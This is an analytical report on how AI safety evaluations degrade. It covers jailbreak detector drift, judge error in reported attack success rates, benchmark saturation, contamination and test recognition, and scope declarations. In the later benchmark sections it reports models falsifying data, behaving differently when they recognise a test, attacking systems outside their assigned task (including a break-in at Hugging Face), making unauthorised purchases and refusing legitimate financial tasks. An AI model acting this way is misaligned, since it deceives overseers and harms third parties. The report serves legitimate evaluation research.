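JailbreaksOverTime, the dataset on which Piet and colleagues tested their detector, is the most detailed record of how jailbreaks change. It holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums. An earlier collection had labelled 2,674 forum prompts as jailbreaks, but the team accepted only about a third of them.

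The other 3,000 come from 188 archived copies of the website JailbreakChat. The site recorded votes but not how often people used each prompt, so the team simulated usage by drawing ten prompts for each day, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes. These 3,000 samples contain only 76 distinct jailbreaks, each combined with many harmful requests.

If the team had reused its early prompts for every later test, it would have kept measuring the detector's initial miss rate of 0.2%, because neither the detector nor the prompts would have changed. The actual miss rate reached 5.5% after nine months. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because a typical four-week period contains only about 360 jailbreaks. A miss rate of 5.5% is about 20 prompts, and one or two popular jailbreaks could account for all of them. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.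 Attackers who could test their prompts against it would probably find its gaps sooner.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts seen so far. In one version, people labelled the new prompts, and in the other, called self-training, the detector trained on its own labels for them. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed. The rows use different false positive rates, so results are comparable only within a row.

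| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | False positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With a month of labelled data and weekly retraining, the detector's own labels were as good as human ones. With only a week of labelled data, the detector's labels helped much less, and they did not help at all if the team retrained every two months.

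Self-training works as long as the detector still recognises most new jailbreaks. Suppose it can recognise jailbreaks that differ from its training examples by up to 10 units on some scale, and that jailbreaks change by 3 units a week. After one week, the new ones are only 3 units away, so the detector labels them correctly, and retraining on those labels allows it to recognise the next week's. After eight weeks without retraining, the latest jailbreaks are 24 units away. The detector labels them harmless, and retraining on those labels reinforces the error.

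An entirely new kind of attack has the same effect immediately. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on jailbreaks from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that generate them automatically and whose output was not in the dataset. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. A detector that retrained itself on this traffic would label most of the attacks harmless and train on those labels.

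The effect of retraining also depended on the model and the choice of data. When the team retrained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model, self-training raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4% at a 1% false positive rate, while human labels reduced it to 0.1%. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about gave slightly worse results than not retraining.

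To find new kinds of attack, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the system replaces the prompt's harmful request with ten others and checks whether a small model answers those too. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main dataset it was less accurate than the self-trained detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. The team suggests using it to alert human analysts, who could then add new attacks to the detector's training data.

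### Newer evidence with dates

These data describe the chatbots and jailbreaks of 2023, and researchers have published little since that follows attacks over time. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) still cites Piet and colleagues for the claim that detectors get worse as attacks change. In *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025, but their analysis covers nine commercial models at a single point in time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) inserted real jailbreaks into a stream of prompts at a fixed point. Its monitor detected the change in 17 of 20 runs, but the paper notes that this was not a natural change over time.

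The best recent evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the security company Sangfor has updated its commercial guard model since April 2026. In two months the company dealt with 15 new kinds of attack or harmful content, 14 of them through a largely automated process. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Some of the authors work for Sangfor, and the count reflects one company's customers, but it suggests that a guard left unchanged for a few months would face many threats that were not in its original tests.

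Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat before the guard is trained on it, rather than relying on the guard's own labels, because new jailbreaks vary too much for reliable automatic detection and unusual traffic may be harmless. Other language models then generate roughly 4,000 labelled examples. The guard's errors on unfamiliar material mostly go in one direction, such as missing most of a new kind of harm, so the system uses the guard's mistakes on these examples to decide which to emphasise in training.

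### How a judge's errors change a reported success rate

Even with fresh prompts, the success rate depends on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship for tests with one answer per prompt:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR is the judge's true positive rate (recall), and FPR is its false positive rate. Both can vary with the system being tested. Suppose a team compares two defences using 1,000 attacks on each. Defence A refuses at length and repeats parts of the request, so the judge flags many harmless answers. Defence B gives short answers, and the judge misses some of the harmful ones.

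| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 300 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 180 (TPR 90%) | 210 (TPR 70%) |
| Harmless answers flagged | 200 of 800 (FPR 25%) | 35 of 700 (FPR 5%) |
| True success rate | 20% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 38% | 24.5% |

Defence A is safer, but the team would choose Defence B.

This kind of error can occur even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because most of the judge's mistakes on the first system are missed harm and most on the second are false alarms. They also cite a real case from earlier work, in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this error with other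 models.

Many tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of several answers to the same request. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to wrongly flag a harmless answer, so more attempts can raise the reported success rate even if the model never gives a harmful one. False alarms add up in the same way when a guard checks every exchange in an agent's task.

### Judges compared with human labels

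*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested automated judges under the conditions in which researchers normally use them. The team ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 answers on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. Reviewers checked 90 ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

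The team labelled only answers that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People rated 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. The team then tested AegisGuard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3 on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, where guessing would be right half the time. The study examines three kinds of shift.

| Shift | Comparison | Result |
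|---|---|---|
| Attack | JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to different attacks | ROC-AUC from 0.48 to 0.64 |
| Model | HarmBench classifier on answers to unmodified requests | 45% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, up to 58% for Gemma 27B |
| Data | Average of the judges on different sets of requests | 53 or 57% accuracy on all 100 (the paper gives both figures), 70% on the 41 easiest |

The shifts also interacted. Unmodified requests were among the hardest cases to judge for Llama but easier for Gemma, so a judge's accuracy on one pair of attack and model does not predict its accuracy on another. With ROC-AUCs this low, moving the threshold would not have helped much.

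The title overstates how poor judges are in general. Most attacks end in a plain refusal, which is easy to judge, and the study left out nearly all of these refusals. Its results apply to answers that one judge had already found suspicious. Those answers matter most for a reported success rate, however, because false alarms among them count as successful attacks. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N, which tries each request up to 10,000 times, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the team corrected for false alarms.

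The design also meant that the study could not measure how much harm StrongREJECT had missed. Huang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels for 330 answers by GPT-4o mini, none of them an explicit refusal, and found errors in both directions. About 22% of the answers were successful jailbreaks. JailbreakRadar's judge caught 98.6% of these, but only 23.6% of the answers it flagged were successful jailbreaks. A version of StrongREJECT that used GPT-4o mini as the judge caught 25.7% of the successful jailbreaks. These figures imply that the first judge would report a success rate of about 92% and the second about 8%.

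Part of this disagreement comes from different definitions of a successful jailbreak. Huang and colleagues require a complete answer that fulfils the request, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* also counts partial compliance and instructions that would not work. A judge's measured accuracy can therefore depend on which team's labels it is tested against.

Huang and colleagues' own judge agreed with their labels 97.3% of the time, and a smaller version agreed 95.2% of the time. They then used the smaller version to score the 12 Llama and GPT models, although the human-labelled jailbreak answers had all come from GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy on the other models' answers is unknown, so part of the apparent improvement in newer models could come from the judge's errors.

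### What can correct a judge's errors

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request before concluding that the attack worked. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flagged answer gives a 22% chance that the model produced something harmful, and five give a 71% chance. The gain would be smaller in practice because errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request will often wrongly flag similar ones.

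The study also proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In the example of the two defences, this gives 18% for A and 21% for B. The order is now right, but both figures are too low because they exclude the harmful answers the judge missed.

The team's third remedy is ReliableBench, a test restricted to the 41 requests that judges handled best. The judges were still wrong about 30% of the time on these requests. Because it leaves out the other requests, the test also no longer covers harms that are hard to recognise. For developers of judges, the team released 971 difficult answers that at most one of the four judges had labelled correctly.

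Adding more judges does not solve the problem. For some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges, so it reports its results under several of them. Readers can then see how much a result depends on the judge, but not which judge is right.

A fuller correction requires both error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula that epidemiologists use to correct for errors in diagnostic tests:

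corrected rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Defence A, this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 20%, and for Defence B, (0.245 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 30%. Both are correct, but the team needs people to label a sample of answers from each defence. If it measures the error rates only on A and reuses them for B, B's corrected rate is −0.8%. The correction then makes the comparison worse, because B appears to stop every attack.

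*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this in real data, though from exam questions rather than safety tests. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. But the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points.

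Fiedler recommends checking J, the difference between TPR and FPR, separately for each model. A judge with a J of 0 is no better than guessing, and two models with very different J values cannot share a correction. Models with similar J values may still need separate corrections. In the example of the two defences, J is 0.65 for both, but the shared correction fails because the individual error rates differ.

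Separate corrections did not fix the biology comparison. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma, and the corrected difference had a 95% interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Another method, which relies mainly on the human-labelled answers and gives a poor judge little weight, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

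## Safety benchmarks carried from one model generation to the next

A safety benchmark can become less informative as models improve, even if its prompts are sound and its judge is accurate. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace its standard test for disallowed content because its recent models scored almost perfectly on it. The model it released that day scored between 98.8% and 100% in every category of the old test, but between 80.3% and 98.9% on the harder replacement. Benchmarks also lose value when their items enter training data, when models recognise that they are being tested, and when dangerous behaviour moves to settings the benchmark does not cover.

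### Scores at the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that the remaining differences could be due to chance or labelling errors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) gives saturation as the reason for retiring the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, a set of requests that the company's models should decline. The test no longer provided "a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety.

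ChatGPT agent is a model that can browse the web, run code and use other tools. OpenAI tested it on both the old set and the new one, the Production Benchmarks, which consists of long conversations that resemble real use. An automated grader checked whether each answer complied with OpenAI's policies. The table shows the percentage of answers that complied for ChatGPT agent and for o3, an earlier model of the same family.

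| Category | ChatGPT agent, old test | ChatGPT agent, new test | o3, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 100% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 100% | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| Hate | 100% | 89.1% (threatening), 92.6% (other) | 74.6%, 84.0% |
| Sexual content about minors | 100% | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| Self-harm | 100% | 90.8% (intent), 94.7% (instructions) | 86.6%, 89.4% |
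| Personal data | 98.8–99.6% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The two models were level on the old test, but ChatGPT agent scored higher in all eleven categories of the new one, averaging 90.0% against 82.3%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported the same pattern a month later. The two open-weight models scored within one or two points of o4-mini on the old test but tended to do significantly better on the new one. The new test also showed that the smaller model did worse than o4-mini on requests for help with violent wrongdoing.

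Some of ChatGPT agent's advantage may come from how OpenAI chose the new conversations. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. If o3 was one of those models, the set contains disproportionately many cases that o3 handles badly, and an equally safe model with different weaknesses would score higher. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for a later test, where it expected earlier models to do worse because the jailbreaks were written to defeat them.

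The new scores also don't measure how often ordinary users receive unsafe answers. To estimate that, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new last answer for conversations representative of real traffic. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with the harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 answers.

### How long the replacements last

OpenAI has since retired several other tests.

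| Date | Retired test | OpenAI's reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Known jailbreaks, based on StrongREJECT | It wanted a harder, more realistic test | Conversations with an attacker that adapts |
| April 2026 | Two tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour | The graders gave misleading results | None until OpenAI corrects them |
| September 2026 | Two prompt-injection tests | Recent models had saturated them | Attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker |

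The StrongREJECT test was already close to its ceiling in July 2025, when o3 and ChatGPT agent both scored between 98.6% and 99.7%. OpenAI replaced it only before the launch of GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Scores on the replacement prompt-injection tests approached the maximum much faster. OpenAI introduced these GPT-Red tests with GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that the next model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct attacks by users. Gray Swan, an outside company, used its own collection of 1,810 attacks and succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario in 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had succeeded only 0.21% of the time, as GPT-Red's hidden attacks did against Astra, 15 independent attempts would have produced a rate of about 3%. Gray Swan's attacks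 were therefore probably harder to resist, and OpenAI's near-perfect internal score did not mean that it had solved prompt injection.

Anthropic's child-safety tests show a similar ceiling. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that four of its models responded harmlessly to 99.65% to 99.95% of single harmful messages. In longer conversations, with another model playing the user, they responded appropriately 96% to 99% of the time. Opus 4.6 scored highest on single messages and tied for the lowest score in conversations. However, the conversation scores had margins of error of two to three percentage points, too wide to rank the models. Anthropic ran fewer than 1,000 conversations across ten areas of risk.

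The single-message test still distinguished some of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 0.35% of messages and Opus 4.6 on 0.05%, a sevenfold difference larger than the margins of error. If those margins are 95% intervals, they imply roughly 10,000 answers per model. A benchmark with a few hundred items could not have detected the difference, so a large benchmark stays useful at scores closer to the ceiling than a small one does.

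Anthropic writes that its conversation tests are "not intended as static benchmarks", and it adds cases as misuse changes. It added conversations about child trafficking and sex tourism for Claude Opus 4.6, and later updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced a set on election integrity. Anthropic has also added single-message evaluations that it calls experimental and higher-difficulty.

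Saturation causes a different problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score is a warning. Once models reach the maximum score, a developer can't use the test to show that a new model is no more capable than the last. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations are saturated and no longer register capability gains.

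### Test items in the training data

Contamination raises a benchmark score without a matching improvement in behaviour, and the score alone cannot be used to tell contamination from real improvement. In March 2026, OpenAI reported results for prompt-injection attacks through email connectors and function calls, but warned that both tests came from data it had used for training. The results therefore did not show how well the model would resist new attacks. These appear to be the two tests that OpenAI retired in September as saturated, so some of the near-perfect scores may have come from familiarity with the attacks.

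A model with web access can also find the answers during a test, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT agent. If the model can look up the solution, a question meant to test whether it can work out a dangerous procedure no longer measures that ability. OpenAI marked the results it knew or suspected to be contaminated, and where necessary compared only models without browsing.

Developers can reduce contamination by keeping the source of some test items out of training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had one attack program write half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test and kept that program's output out of the training data. It also built some tests after training finished. Both methods work better for a test's first use than for later ones, because developers may train the next model on the failures the test revealed.

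### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users. Researchers check its chain of thought for remarks about being tested. In two sets of tests that OpenAI reported in September 2026, such remarks appeared more often in GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than in that of earlier models.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
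|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks, run by OpenAI | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9.6% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage, run by Apollo Research at very high reasoning effort | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) | 41.1% |
| The same tests at maximum reasoning effort | – | 50.6% |

For the coding test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work and had each model write the next turn using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer, so those tasks do not explain its better result. Astra may still have done better because it recognised tests without saying so, since OpenAI also found that it could control the content of its chain of thought better than Sol could.

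Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one scenario, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra often identified its situation as a possible test, and Apollo had only three days to examine it. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised the simulation, the test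 overstates the danger. However, the institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before going beyond their assigned tasks.

Test recognition undermines comparisons between models when a benchmark is used over several generations. GPT-5.5's successor may detect that a scenario is artificial when GPT-5.5 did not, so a fall in misbehaviour could partly come from better detection of tests. OpenAI suggests treating results affected by test recognition much like results from contaminated tests.

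### Dangerous behaviour outside the test

Chat benchmarks test a model's written responses, so they don't measure the harm an agent can cause through its actions. ChatGPT agent scored 100% in most categories of the old chat test but resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private information while browsing. The o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, resisted 75%. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for that version of Operator. The chat test could not have revealed either decline. Chat guards have the same limitation when developers use them to check agents' tool calls.

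By 2026, OpenAI was also testing agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. Without instructions on when to ask users for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tasks, and Astra did so in 3.4%. With these instructions, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The product includes the instructions by default, so the second pair of rates is closer to what users would see.

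Developers sometimes learn which setting their tests lack only after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on difficult problems from the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which a model could obtain the answer to such a problem by attacking a system outside its task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

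### What two reviews found

Most published safety benchmarks share these weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them by three criteria: which risks a benchmark covers, how it quantifies them, and how well its measurements relate to real-world harm. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative.

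| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known risks with predefined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass rate | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Explicitly specifies the risks it covers | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

About two thirds of the benchmarks leave users to infer their scope. A high share also use fixed data, which makes maintenance important because these benchmarks change only if someone revises them. Yu and colleagues examine AIR 2024, for example, which takes its risk categories from government rules and company policies. Its developers plan to update the categories but have not established a way to renew the prompts or accept outside contributions.

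The European Union could give safety benchmarks legal weight. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as large-scale harm to public health or security. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes that regulators identify these models using safety benchmarks alongside capability tests. Every model would first undergo inexpensive tests of capability, manipulation and loss of control. Regulators would require more expensive safety tests only for models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for use in high-risk fields.

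Vanschoren expects static safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models advance. He recommends that a group of experts review them continuously, and he suggests updating them every six months. The study presents his opinion, not the Commission's position.

Frequent benchmark updates would complicate any legal threshold. Suppose a rule allowed unsafe answers to at most 5% of requests for help with violent wrongdoing. ChatGPT agent would pass on OpenAI's old test, with 0% unsafe answers, and fail on the new one, with 6.7%. Regulators would have to reset the threshold whenever the benchmark became harder.

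### The case for keeping old benchmarks

Old benchmarks are easy to run because the prompts and scoring rules already exist and an automated judge can grade the answers. They can also catch regressions that newer tests miss. Anthropic found on its standard tests that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations, the new model did about as well as Mythos 5. If Anthropic had kept only the conversation tests, it might have missed the change.

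OpenAI likewise checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and in September 2026 it still used the image tests it had introduced with ChatGPT agent. Such checks catch regressions only in the behaviour they measure. OpenAI's April 2025 launch tests included none for sycophancy, so they could not detect that problem.

Keeping a benchmark's prompts the same is not enough to make scores comparable over time, because the grading can change. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent in several languages, it used a stricter grader than it had used for an earlier model, deep research. It estimated that the new grader would have lowered the earlier model's scores by about 3%, but it published those scores unadjusted. Updates to Perspective, the toxicity classifier HELM uses, also changed HELM's toxicity rankings. OpenAI now warns that scores in different system cards are generally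 not directly comparable, since its policies, graders and data change.

When OpenAI tests a new model, it also retests older ones, but it uses their latest versions, which may differ from those it tested at launch. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without identifying which of the dated versions in its API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced them. An outside auditor who repeats a test and gets a different result therefore cannot tell whether the model or the method caused the difference.

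### What a high score still shows

A high score on an old benchmark still shows that a model handles requests like those in the test, as judged by that test's rules. However, Vanschoren notes that many models failed more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard and has some private prompts to prevent gaming. Fine-tuning can also damage a model that once did well, as happened when Qwen3 8B was trained on SafeChain. Developers of smaller or modified models can therefore still learn from a test that no longer separates OpenAI's best models.

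A model with a perfect score may still give unsafe answers. If it gives none to n independent requests, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on such requests is about 3/n. For 1,000 requests, that limit is about 0.3%, or 3,000 unsafe answers per million similar requests.

The number of unsafe answers users receive also depends on how often they make such requests. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

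estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

Yu and colleagues apply the method to Claude 3 Haiku's results on AIR 2024, estimating each category's share of real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of real queries, so the estimated exposure is about 1 in 90,000 queries. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93%, for an exposure of about 1 in 110. Exposure is therefore about 800 times higher for sexual content, although the refusal rates differ by 13 points. The published table gives a lower figure for sexual content (0.12% instead of 0.90%) and a higher one for violence (1.15% instead of 0.15%), apparently because Yu and colleagues swapped the two rows. The method assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the benchmark.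 Developers can check this by testing a model on representative conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

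## Written declarations of what a safety tool was validated for

A scope declaration is a written statement of the conditions under which a tool's validation holds. Few of the tools in the preceding cases came with a complete one. Without one, people may reuse a tool in conditions where it fails. The European launcher Ariane 5, for example, failed on its first flight because of guidance software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

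### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, an Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

One routine aligned the system's sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier rockets, this let a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds restart without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would share the same software. The routine calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

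Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The back-up unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

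The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or large safety margins would keep those values in range. This was true of the horizontal-velocity variable on Ariane 4. But the source code did not record the reasoning, and the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

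The supplier tested the unit rigorously, but never with that trajectory. In 1992 the project also decided to leave the real units out of its full flight simulations, partly because it considered them already qualified. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the error. It wanted a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device, and trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Both are needed because a declared limit is useful only if someone compares it with a description of the new conditions.

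### How the car industry handles reuse

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a procedure for parts whose developers do not know which vehicle will use them. It calls such a part a safety element out of context. Typical examples are microcontrollers and communication software.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, describes how a supplier develops and tests a part for the safety requirements and environment it assumes the part will face. A safety manual lists these assumed requirements and the assumptions of use, which are conditions the customer must satisfy. The customer, called the integrator because it builds the part into a larger system, must verify that the assumed requirements match its own and that each assumption holds. If it cannot verify this, it must reject the part or add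 other safety measures.

Suppose a program that locks a parked car's steering column was designed on the assumption that its speed signal carries an error check. If the integrator's signal lacks that check, the integrator must add one, because a false reading of zero could lock the steering while the car is moving. The integrator must also ensure that unneeded functions stay inactive. This rule would have required Ariane 5's engineers to keep the alignment routine inactive when it was not needed.

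*Abbreviations and Definitions*, from the chip maker Microchip, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use. But in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues point out that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 specifies what information integrators need but not how to reuse parts systematically. They propose contracts that pair each guarantee with the assumptions it depends on. If a guarantee rests on a test, the test conditions become assumptions. Strong assumptions must hold wherever the part is used, while weak ones matter only for particular guarantees. They demonstrated the method on one component, which positions the lifting arm of two construction machines.

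A guard model could have similar contracts. A strong assumption might be that it receives the whole message. A weak assumption might be that the message is in Hindi, paired with a guarantee that the guard misses at most 15% of harmful Hindi prompts. Engineers can measure a speed signal before they sell a car, but a guard's accuracy also depends on which jailbreaks people will use, and those can change soon after the guard is tested.

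### Proposals for AI

The oldest formats for such declarations in AI are model cards, introduced in 2019, and datasheets, which became established around the same time. Datasheets explain how a dataset was made and what it is for. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) finds that neither format requires developers to link each result to the exact benchmark, metric and prompts used. It proposes a one-page summary that includes these links and lists the languages and input types tested.

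In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a separate project with a similar name, software that collects published results and benchmark descriptions and shows readers what is missing. Yu and colleagues recommend that each safety benchmark list its known blind spots and record the exact versions of the model, judge and system prompts. For reward models, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to treat scoring rubrics, prompts, thresholds and normalisation as part of the reward and to version them together with the model. Hartmann and colleagues set out requirements for a successor to the Perspective API. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao (2026) proposes safety claims that software can read.

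| Proposal | What it records | Who checks it | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards and datasheets | Purpose, construction and, for models, test results | Readers | Wide use of model cards, including for Perspective |
| Dhar and colleagues | Languages, input types, metrics, prompts, outside risk assessments | Readers, who can challenge a claim | Three sample cards; no user study |
| Reuel and colleagues | Test settings, documentation, who reported each score | Software flags gaps | 5,816 models; 12 interviews |
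| Yu and colleagues | Blind spots and exact versions | Benchmark developers, with a checklist | One example benchmark |
| Liu and colleagues | Everything that determines a reward | Nobody specified | None |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Versions, scope, results by language, annotation methods | Independent auditors | None |
| Zhao | One measured property, its evidence and its context | Software, before deployment | One illustrative case |

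Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements, five technical and five about governance. The technical ones are that a tool has citable versions, comes with a statement of what it measures and where that stops applying, accounts for who is speaking to whom, reflects how much people agree about a text, and reports results for each language. The governance requirements are independence from the systems it tests, openness to outside audit, a definition developed with affected communities, published audits and corrections, and funding that does not depend on one organisation.

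Parts of these declarations already exist. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, gives each test a version number and records changes that make old scores not comparable with new ones. Other requirements will be harder to meet together, because scoring a comment in context and publishing who labelled the data both require more personal information, often about people who are already targets of abuse. Scope is also harder to state for guard models that accept a written policy as part of their prompt. Hartmann and colleagues note that whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful, and that nobody carefully tracks versions of these prompts.

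A reward model's declaration would also have to state what the model is meant to be used for. Liu and colleagues advise testing a reward model on selection if it will be used for selection, and judging it by the policy model it produces if it will be used for reinforcement learning. The mismatched reward models built on Llama could have passed a selection test and still failed the test for reinforcement learning.

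### Safety claims that software can combine

Zhao's basic unit is a record with six fields: the property's identifier, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. One example gives an image classifier's accuracy under a standard attack as 0.85 and names the model architecture, dataset and software version. The evidence field includes a hash, a short code computed from the classifier's file that changes if anyone alters the file. A team that holds the file can detect whether it has been replaced under the same name. Users of an online service such as Perspective cannot compute the hash and would have to trust the provider.

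Rules then calculate new claims when developers combine components. In Zhao's case study, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and its developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The new value is

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

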